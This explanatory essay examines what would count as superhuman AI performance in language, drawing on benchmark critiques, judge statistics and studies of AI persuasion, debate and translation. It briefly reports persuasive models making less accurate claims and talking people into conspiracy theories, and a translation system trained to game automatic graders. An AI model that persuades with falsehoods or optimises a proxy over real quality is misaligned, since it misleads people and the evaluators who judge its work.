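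The OpenAI model that solved hundreds of open problems also wrote up its solutions, which many readers found very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained that the ideas were hard to find in the AI proofs she had examined. She said the models learn to find answers, not to help people understand them, according to *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

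This doesn't prove that the model can't explain. OpenAI published the manuscripts as raw research data and has promised better exposition in future releases, so it may have put little effort into the writing. Some results were also easy to understand. When Alpöge presented an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026, mathematicians quickly understood the example and why they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. But a counterexample can be short enough to check by hand. The writer of a long proof has to choose what to emphasise and what to leave out. Lean accepts a proof whether or not anyone can follow it, so training a model only on Lean's verdicts doesn't reward it for making those choices well.

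## What would count as superhuman performance in language?

A language system outscored people on GLUE, a test of English made up of nine reading tasks, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019) that the best system scored 88.4 in July 2019 and people scored 87.1. They built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement, but by 2023 the human score ranked eighth on it, and many researchers had concluded that the leading systems were superhuman.

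### How the first human baselines went wrong

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores on language benchmarks came from. One SuperGLUE task, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. The systems answered all 3,245 test questions, while people answered only 100, about 3%. The majority human answer was right 89% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the best of the five leading systems. A random sample of 100 questions is unbiased, but its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the people may well have been as good as the best system.

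The people also had little reason to try hard. Those who filled in missing names in news stories earned an average of $3.60 an hour, though workers on six other tasks earned $23.75. Low pay doesn't prove that anyone was careless. But even if everyone tried hard, these systems only had to beat people who had signed up on a crowdsourcing website, whereas IBM tested Deep Blue against Kasparov.

The answer keys contained mistakes as well. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the correct answer in the key was that washing your hair with it is bad. For a question about what affects an object's motion, the key listed "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. If 5% of a key is wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%, and a system that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the mistakes. A system can do this by picking up patterns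 in how the question writers worked. In some tests of whether a second sentence follows from a first, models did surprisingly well without seeing the first, often because a word such as "not" in the second indicated the answer.

Even a sound comparison would have revealed little about writing, because Wang and colleagues accepted only tasks with an automatic score that agreed well with human judgement, which ruled out some text-generation tasks. Declerck and colleagues also point out that nobody had shown that people were still better than the systems. Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers could easily make the same mistakes when testing much stronger ones.

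### Better than whom?

The *comparator* is the person or group that a system has to beat, and researchers choose very different ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". These are reasonable choices for judging when AI reaches a human level, which is the aim of both papers. But beating either one at writing summaries would show only that a system is above average.

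*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the "Levels of AGI", compares AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Below the "Superhuman" level, an "Exceptional" system reaches at least the 99th percentile of this group, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Competent" system the 50th. The paper rated the leading chatbots as Competent at short essays as of September 2023.

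Establishing the higher levels by random sampling takes many people. If one professional writer in twenty is better than a system, a random sample of twenty still has a 36% chance of including none of those better writers. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred is better, a system would have to beat about 300 randomly chosen writers without a loss. Testing the best performers directly is more practical. In chess, tournaments identify them by the same rules that decide the games. For summaries or jokes, someone first has to judge who the best writers are, so the choice of whom to test the system against already depends on taste.

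The comparator could also be a team. A newspaper summary often passes through an editor, and a contract may have several lawyers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares systems with groups of experts working under identical constraints, and asks for a statistically significant margin:

m = (average score of the system − average score of the experts) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between them across n tasks, and the paper suggests requiring m to be at least 2. If the system leads by an average of 4 points over 25 tasks and s is 10, then m = 4 / (10/5) = 2 and it passes. With 2,500 tasks and the same s, a lead of 0.4 points would also pass. Significance is evidence that a lead is real, but the lead may still be small, so a claim should also report its size.

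### What counts, and under what conditions?

A teacher's explanation of fractions could succeed in several ways. The pupil might enjoy it, do better on a test that afternoon, or still understand fractions a year later. A different teacher, or a program, may be best at each of these. Morris and colleagues recommend testing AI on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score automatically. They expect open-ended tasks to reflect real use better than traditional measures do.

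On cooperative tasks, a superhuman system should also do reasonably well with many kinds of people. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) suggests this standard for general-sum games, including when people don't play rationally, and relies partly on human experts to judge whether a system meets it. For teaching, researchers could instead randomly assign similar pupils to the program or to outstanding teachers and compare how much they learn.

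The two sides also need comparable conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. For writing, time, length and the number of drafts ought to match too, since a system that writes a hundred summaries and submits the best one has an advantage over an editor who writes one. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should be allowed AI tools, and suggest that it depends on how people would do the task without the system being tested. For example, a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids if people would otherwise drive with them. Similarly, a lawyer who normally uses a search engine shouldn't have to work without one.

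Equal conditions may still be unfair to people. Ten minutes is plenty for a language model to write a story, but a novelist might need a month. A ten-minute contest is a good test of who writes better in ten minutes, but any claim about the best stories people can write should be based on stories whose authors took as long as they wanted.

Readers can check these details only if researchers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers who give no human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found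 many of the recommended details in only some reports and a few in none. The standard covers a narrow field, but the same details matter for a claim about summaries.

### Average and worst cases

A system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would notice. Deliberate attacks exposed KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, but chess engines also blunder in ordinary positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same.

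It usually did, but in about 180 of 200,000 random positions (0.09%), the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that gave White a chance of checkmate. Its estimate of Black's winning chances then fell from 68% to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced such failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

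Rare blunders hardly affect a chess rating, because each can lose at most one game. They matter more in medical advice, where a single wrong dose could outweigh many slightly better answers. The best doctors also make rare blunders, so a fair comparison would look at how often they and the system make them, and how serious they are. Measuring how often a system makes rare blunders takes many tests. A system that fails in three of every thousand conversations on average has a 5% chance of getting through a thousand test conversations without a failure.

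### Why judges make large differences look small

Suppose a system always writes the better of two summaries, and a reader recognises the better one with probability q. The system then wins only a share q of the comparisons, because the reader sometimes picks the wrong summary. On the Elo scale, an expected score of E corresponds to a rating gap of

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

(This is the Bradley–Terry model in other units, and a lead of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale equals about 174 points.) If q = 0.75, the system wins three comparisons for each one it loses, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or 191 points. In chess, a 700-point gap means an expected score of 0.98. No system could reach that score with this reader, however good its summaries.

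Few systems are better every time. If a system's summary is better in a share s of the pairs, and the reader picks the better summary with probability q, the system can win in two ways. Either its summary is better and the reader notices, or its summary is worse and the reader errs, so its share of wins is sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

| How often the system's summary is really better | Elo gap with a perfect judge | Elo gap with a judge who is right 75% of the time |
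|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 89 |
| 90% | 382 | 147 |
| 98% | 676 | 182 |
| 100% | No limit | 191 |

With the fallible judge, a system that is always better scores only 44 points higher than one that is better nine times in ten. Collecting more comparisons would measure this difference more precisely but wouldn't widen it. A panel can help if its members make mistakes independently. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 96.6% of the time, and the always-better system's lead over its opponent grows from 191 to 580 points.

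Researchers who know q can use a system's share of wins to calculate how often its summaries are better, but small errors in q change the result a lot. If a system wins 70% of comparisons, its summaries are better 90% of the time if q is 0.75, and always better if q is 0.70. Researchers can estimate q by adding pairs with a known answer, such as an accurate summary and a copy with the wrong closing date. But this measures how well judges spot wrong dates, and they may be much worse at noticing a weak ending.

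The calculation also assumes that q is the same for every pair. In practice, judges probably see large differences more easily than small ones, so a much better system might win more often than a slightly better one. We therefore can't tell from a modest Elo gap alone whether the AI is only a little better than the best writers or whether the judges can't see most of the difference.

### When readers simply want different things

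A system can also win 75% of comparisons when no judge has made a mistake. For example, three in four readers might prefer its short summary, while the fourth prefers the human one because it has more detail. The Elo gap is again 191 points.

Asking the same readers again, after they have forgotten their first answers, helps to show whether they disagree because of taste or random error. Readers who differ only in taste will repeat their choices. If each reader instead has an independent 75% chance of picking the better summary each time, a reader's two choices will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). But repeated choices don't prove that a difference is one of taste, because a reader who mistakes length for quality may do so every time.

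Declerck and colleagues say people who label texts may disagree because they are inattentive, because they see the matter from different perspectives, or because the instructions leave several answers open. Instructions are the easiest of these to fix. "Which summary is better?" is vague, but "Which summary would help a commuter with one minute to spare?" gives readers a common purpose. Researchers who want everyone to apply one standard should write it into the guidelines, while those who want to study differences of opinion should let people express them. Either way, Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing individual verdicts, so that others can see whether a 75% result came from four readers who agreed on most texts or from readers split into two camps.

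Even if no single text is best for everyone, a claim of superhuman performance can still make sense for a stated audience, or for the ability to adapt to different readers. In the example, a system that asked each reader what she wanted and wrote two good summaries might beat the human summary with nearly everyone, though no single summary could. A fair comparison would be with a human writer who was also allowed to ask.

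### Evidence from later events and from consistency

Later outcomes, such as a pupil's exam results or whether a contract holds up in court, can reveal quality that evaluators missed. But some decisions prevent us from observing the outcome. As Fluri and colleagues note, if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would commit another crime if released. Outcomes also depend on much besides the text, so researchers need many cases, or random assignment, to isolate the text's effect.

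When no outcome is available, researchers can still look for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues found Leela's blunders without knowing the right evaluation of any position, using only a rule about how two right evaluations must be related. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though researchers can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

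The same method works for some judgements in words. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made some of the records worse. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even if they disagreed about who deserves bail. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the example shows how the method works, not how often current models make this error.

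A system can pass such checks and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything will never contradict itself about whether an event will or won't happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) therefore tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. It applied ten kinds of check to a range of language models and compared their violations with their Brier scores on events that had since been decided.

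The best check used conditional probabilities. A forecaster's probability for A, multiplied by its probability for B if A happens, should equal its probability for both. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of this rule had a correlation of up to 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that broke it more tended to forecast worse. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less reliable. By one measure, its correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions made from news articles.

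Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. They built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had used for the corrections, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Consistency is therefore more useful for finding faults than as a training target.

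Consistency checks are even more limited for stories and jokes. A lawyer whose advice changes when a client rewords the same facts has made a mistake somewhere, but an author can write two different stories from the same idea without making one. These checks can expose errors that count against a claim of superhuman performance, but they can't show which of two error-free texts is better.

### Ratings that ignore repeated questions

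Even with good judges, a rating depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose one system beats another in 70% of comparisons on business letters and 40% on stories. With equal numbers of each, it wins 55% overall and ranks first. If users request three stories for every letter, it wins 47.5% and ranks second.

Elo ratings on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users submit requests and compare the answers, reflect average performance on whatever people submit. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept adding models with the highest possible Elo rating. The new models specialised in skills common among the requests and neglected the others.

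Liu and colleagues propose treating the evaluation as a three-player game. The *king* chooses a model, the *rebel* chooses a challenger, and the third player chooses a request, earning points when the request separates the two models. They find an equilibrium of this game and rate each model by how well it would do if the king chose it while the other players kept to their equilibrium strategies. Adding an exact copy of a request gives the third player no new option, so it needn't affect the ratings.

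Equilibria generally aren't interchangeable in a game with three players, so Liu and colleagues also needed a rule for choosing one. Their rule measures how similar the options are and makes exact copies share the weight of one. If every request had equal weight instead, a request with a hundred copies would get a hundred times the weight it should.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models and 500 requests, then added copies of requests on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies, its Elo ranking had dropped significantly, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings with up to 500 copies. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another rating that duplicates don't affect, for games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests partly align.

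These ratings reduce the influence of popular or repeated requests, but any faults in the verdicts still affect them. In the experiment with 17 models, the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may favour its own answers. The ratings also only compare the candidates with one another. To show that a model is superhuman, researchers would have to include answers by the best human writers, which is expensive because every candidate must answer every request.

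### A checklist for superhuman claims

Suppose a company announces that its model writes better newspaper summaries than people do. These questions would help to establish how much it has shown:

- Who were the people? Strong evidence would come from editors with outstanding reputations, working for good pay, and alone or in teams as they normally do.
- What did "better" mean? It could mean that readers preferred the summary, remembered more of the article or made fewer mistakes about it.
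- Did both sides have suitable time, tools and lengths, and the same number of drafts?
- How large was the lead, and how uncertain?
- How bad were the worst summaries on each side, and did anyone actively look for bad ones?
- How often did judges spot differences that were known in advance, and did they repeat their verdicts?
- Would the result survive a different mix of articles or readers?

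## Can AI out-argue the best human persuaders?

People argue in ordinary free text, but unlike with summaries, nobody has to judge which text is better. Researchers can instead ask readers for their opinion on the issue before and after a conversation, or measure how much they give to charity. The result of one conversation is much less exact than a checkmate because people change their answers for many reasons, but most of that noise averages out over a thousand conversations.

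Until recently, these comparisons used weak human persuaders. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 received a few personal details about its opponents and was more convincing than they were in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner, according to FBK, an Italian research institute. But its opponents were ordinary participants, so the result is little evidence of how AI compares with skilled persuaders.

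### Champions, canvassers and crowd workers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They ran four preregistered experiments, fixing their plans before collecting the data, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, published the results in June 2026 and a revised version in November.

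In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly connected each participant to an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. They had a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. If comparable people average 55 after talking to a persuader and 45 after the neutral chat, the persuader's effect is 10 points.

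The AI side consisted of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their instructions were to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The human side consisted of five groups:

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Crowd workers representative of the UK, with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
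| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returning members of the same group, after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

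The debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue for. They had a financial incentive to try hard. The best performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000, and debaters also earned a bonus per conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50.

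For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much they had persuaded the other person in each earlier conversation, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% range −0.5 to 2.5). In an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

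Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness. The first two experiments gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because returning debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

That result needs some care because each debater had only about twenty conversations per experiment. With so few, luck can make a mediocre persuader look brilliant, so the researchers used a method that pulls each estimate towards the group's average. This also makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's at the usual 5% threshold. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed that threshold by chance, so there is still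 no sign of a person who could match the AI.

World-class debaters did only about a point better than crowd workers who had come through a tournament, and the professional canvassers did slightly worse than the crowd workers. Success at debating or fundraising therefore seems a poor guide to who will persuade strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Still, few studies have compared language models with people this carefully chosen, prepared and paid.

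### The same AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a *constrained* AI to the second experiment. Its replies averaged about 51 words and took about 92 seconds.

With limits on speed and length, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, the best human group. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to +1.6. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

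One reading is that the AI won fairly and the constraint is an artificial handicap. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining far more positions than he could, and nobody thinks it had to calculate at his speed to count as the better player. Writing quickly is part of persuading someone in a text conversation, just as calculating quickly is part of chess. The debaters were free to write 300 words but couldn't do it fast enough. An organisation that wants to change people's minds by text message will care which persuader shifts their views more, and it won't slow its AI down to match human speed.

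The comparison with chess is imperfect, though. A chess engine uses its speed to choose a better move, but it still makes only one move per turn. The AI may have used some of its speed to choose its arguments, but it used much of it to give the reader more of them, like a lawyer allowed to speak five times as long as the other side. On this reading, the AI said more in the time available but was no more persuasive per word.

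Some details of the experiment favour the second reading. Participants couldn't copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but they acknowledge that the ban may have slowed people down. Outside the experiment, a campaigner could paste in a paragraph she had written earlier. Nobody has tested how much of the gap that would close.

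Other details make the AI's result more impressive. The coached debaters' messages had grown to about 61 words, so the constrained AI tied with them while writing less. The debaters had also spent around 16 paid hours preparing for ten known topics. The AI had been instructed to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages, so different instructions might have made its short ones more persuasive.

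The AI got reliably better results than any human group in the study when text conversations had no length limit, which makes a good case that it is superhuman at that task. But the evidence supports only a tie with very good, well-prepared people in a contest with equal time and words.

### More facts, and not always true ones

The researchers think the AI persuaded people by putting more facts into each conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Participants also rated their partner's arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower when the AI was constrained. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they found the constrained AI more human-like. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in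 average persuasiveness.

This doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the facts. The constraint changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, and a longer message also has room for clearer explanations and more replies to objections. The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by facts alone. Their increase of 1.6 claims was a 54% rise, which implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the constrained AI in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the uncertainty range just included zero. The debaters may have chosen their facts better or used each one more effectively.

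Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the result reassuring. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if people respond to evidence, what anyone can persuade them of ultimately depends on what can reasonably be claimed about the world. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points), which gives his argument some support.

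But a false claim can look like evidence to someone who doesn't check it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in an earlier study of 19 language models, by some of the same researchers, the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was instructed to deliver facts rather than, say, tell stories. AI has talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

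Anyone who wants to use persuasion as the missing win condition for language would find changes in opinion a convenient training reward, because software can record them without a judge. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that, in the study of 19 models, training for persuasion made more difference than model size. But this reward, like a reader's vote, doesn't distinguish an argument that informs people from one that misleads them.

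### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because getting people to give money is harder than changing their answers on a survey. Earlier work had also found that conversations dense with information were less effective at producing political action. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, paid £140 an hour, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

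Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers by 6.4p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is uncertain because the 95% range for the canvassers' effect runs from almost nothing to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between the two is more certain, with a range from 6.4p to 15.1p.

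The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on empathy and on how enjoyable it was to talk to. This suggests that it did more than give people a lot of facts. But the canvassers were typing, which isn't how they usually work, and the stakes were low, since the firm's own donors had given an average of about £36 each.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or an AI had caused them. After about four and a half months, the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable. This follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it doesn't favour the human persuaders, but it does show that a persuader can succeed in a conversation without changing someone's mind for good.

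Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get people into a conversation. Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this is the harder part, because participants in these studies were paid to listen. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest for a technology that beats world champions.

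Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper", but argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to such a tool, its effects should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of them. This may be partly because small effects are hard to detect in an election. The lack of evidence is still a good reason to state the conditions with any claim of superhuman persuasion: a willing reader, a text conversation and about 15 minutes.

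### Formal debates

IBM built Project Debater to compete in formal debates, where both sides get equal time and answer each other in front of an audience. In February 2019 it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former world debating finalist. The winner was whoever persuaded more of the audience to change sides. Natarajan won, as support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%.

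The scoring method helped Natarajan a little, because a side that starts with 79% support has few people left to convert and many to lose. Still, the machine lost even though both sides had equal speaking time and 58% of the audience said it had done more to enrich their knowledge, compared with only 20% who chose Natarajan. This was a single debate, and Project Debater is now an old system, but the result is a reason not to assume that facts always win.

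IBM then moved away from contests between people and machines. In November 2019 it staged a debate at the Cambridge Union in which each team had two people and one Project Debater machine (Mitchell, 2021). They debated whether AI would bring more harm than good. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, argued that it would, but told Fortune (2019) that he thought AI could do "tremendous good". Debaters often argue for positions they don't hold, so winning a debate isn't good evidence that the winner is right.

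*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Five raters assessed each six-turn debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally did better than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, but only equally well on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

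With 100 debates, a win rate of 51.2% is indistinguishable from an even record. The ranking is also rough, because each person took part in only about five debates. The AI did about as well as one would expect of a good, experienced debater, which is well short of superhuman. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and is far weaker than today's best models, so a new test could easily turn out differently. But both here and in the tie with the constrained AI, the AI was about as good as skilled people when it couldn't say much more than they did.

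A spoken debate would also take away much of the AI's advantage in speed, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. It would bring in voice, timing and rapport, which could help either side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so a human speaker's presence may not decide the outcome.

An audience may also respond differently if it knows that one side is a machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) found that language models often swayed participants and audiences in debates, but people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical. Other research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

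The bigger difference is that participants in the text conversations heard from only one persuader, who could make 37 claims without a rival pointing out the false ones. A rival has a strong incentive to do that, which is why researchers have proposed debate as a training game. A rival might also prepare for the AI's habits, as the attackers of KataGo did. Or she might have time to answer only three of the 37 claims, leaving the audience believing the rest. The coached debaters had studied the AI more closely than most opponents will, but they never argued against it in front of the same reader.

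## Can AI write, translate or joke better than the best humans?

People have to judge whether a translation, a story or a joke is good, whereas software can count the money a fundraiser brings in. Translation gives judges the most to agree on, because the original text determines what the translation should mean. Readers of fiction rely more on taste, and three people who read the same two jokes often disagree about which is funnier.

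### An early claim of parity in translation

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Evaluators had scored sentences one at a time and rated the system's about as highly as those by professional translators. Later that year, Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed the same translations to professional translators, who found the machine's about as accurate as the human ones when they saw isolated sentences, but preferred the human translations when they saw whole articles.

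Some translation mistakes show up only across a whole article. Suppose a translation calls a company Red Cliff in the first paragraph and Chibi, its Chinese name, in the fourth. Both sentences look fine alone, but a reader will think there are two companies.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) tested newer systems by having professionals mark individual errors. They too could tell human translations from machine ones. Their ratings correlated only weakly with those WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, had collected from crowd workers or from a mix of researchers and translators.

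WMT's 2019 results had also led to claims that machines translated as well as humans, or even better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-ran the evaluation for three language directions and upheld only the claim of parity from English into German. One problem was that the judges of German-to-English translations had compared them with a reference translation. Judges who do this may favor a text that resembles the reference over one that is more faithful to the original.

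### When systems outrank the human translation

By 2025, WMT was using whole documents, choosing difficult ones where it could, and relying mostly on professional or experienced judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

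For 15 of the pairs, the judges also scored a human translation, treating it like any other entry. The human translation finished in the top group in only six of them. Scores within that group are too close to separate statistically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten. The table shows some of the largest gaps in each direction. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the judges differed.

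| Translation | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

How much these wins mean depends on the human translations. Professional agencies produced most of them, with a different sponsor for each language pair, so their quality probably varied. Kocmi and colleagues caution that they contain errors and don't necessarily get the editing that a sworn or published translation would. The Russian one looks especially weak, since it ranked around tenth and AI graders also gave it the lowest average score of any human translation they checked. (AI graders aren't a safe guide either. They gave the Icelandic translation the second-lowest score, along with the Egyptian Arabic one to within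 a tenth of a point, but experienced Icelandic translators put it ten points ahead of every system.)

The judges weren't equally reliable. On passages that everyone scored, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese, and the paper lists only one annotator for Czech to German. A researcher with translation experience therefore re-marked 40 documents in Serbian. She found obvious errors the official judges had missed and correct passages they had marked as wrong. But Gemini still clearly beat the human translation on both errors and overall score.

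She also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which departed from the original wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. They made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. A system that ranked in the middle overall had the highest share, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors, so an error count alone would not have shown this strength.

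This matters most for literature. Literary texts got the highest scores of any type, but Kocmi and colleagues note that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. The English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and nobody compared the systems with a translator of major literary works such as Proust's.

AI therefore translates better than a commissioned professional in many language pairs, at least in these tests. That is a high standard, but it doesn't show that AI is better than the best translators working as they would for publication. Newer systems have come out since then, and *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on newer translation models, cites a further round of human evaluation at WMT in 2026.

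A 2025 result also shows why human judges are still necessary. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse in human evaluation. Its developers had trained it to raise scores from some of the same kinds of automatic grader. As with reward models, optimising for a proxy produced gains that human judges didn't see.

### A novelist against GPT-4

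The original text limits what a good translation can be. Fiction writers have far more freedom, and researchers evaluating their work have to decide which readers' opinions count.

*Pron vs Prompt* (2024) set up a contest in the spirit of Deep Blue's match with Kasparov. Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist, and GPT-4 each proposed thirty titles, then wrote a short piece for each of the sixty. In 5,400 assessments, literary critics and scholars rated Pron's work far higher.

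This novelist was an unusually strong comparator, because most studies use ordinary writers. But the study used only one, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Imitating fifty authors

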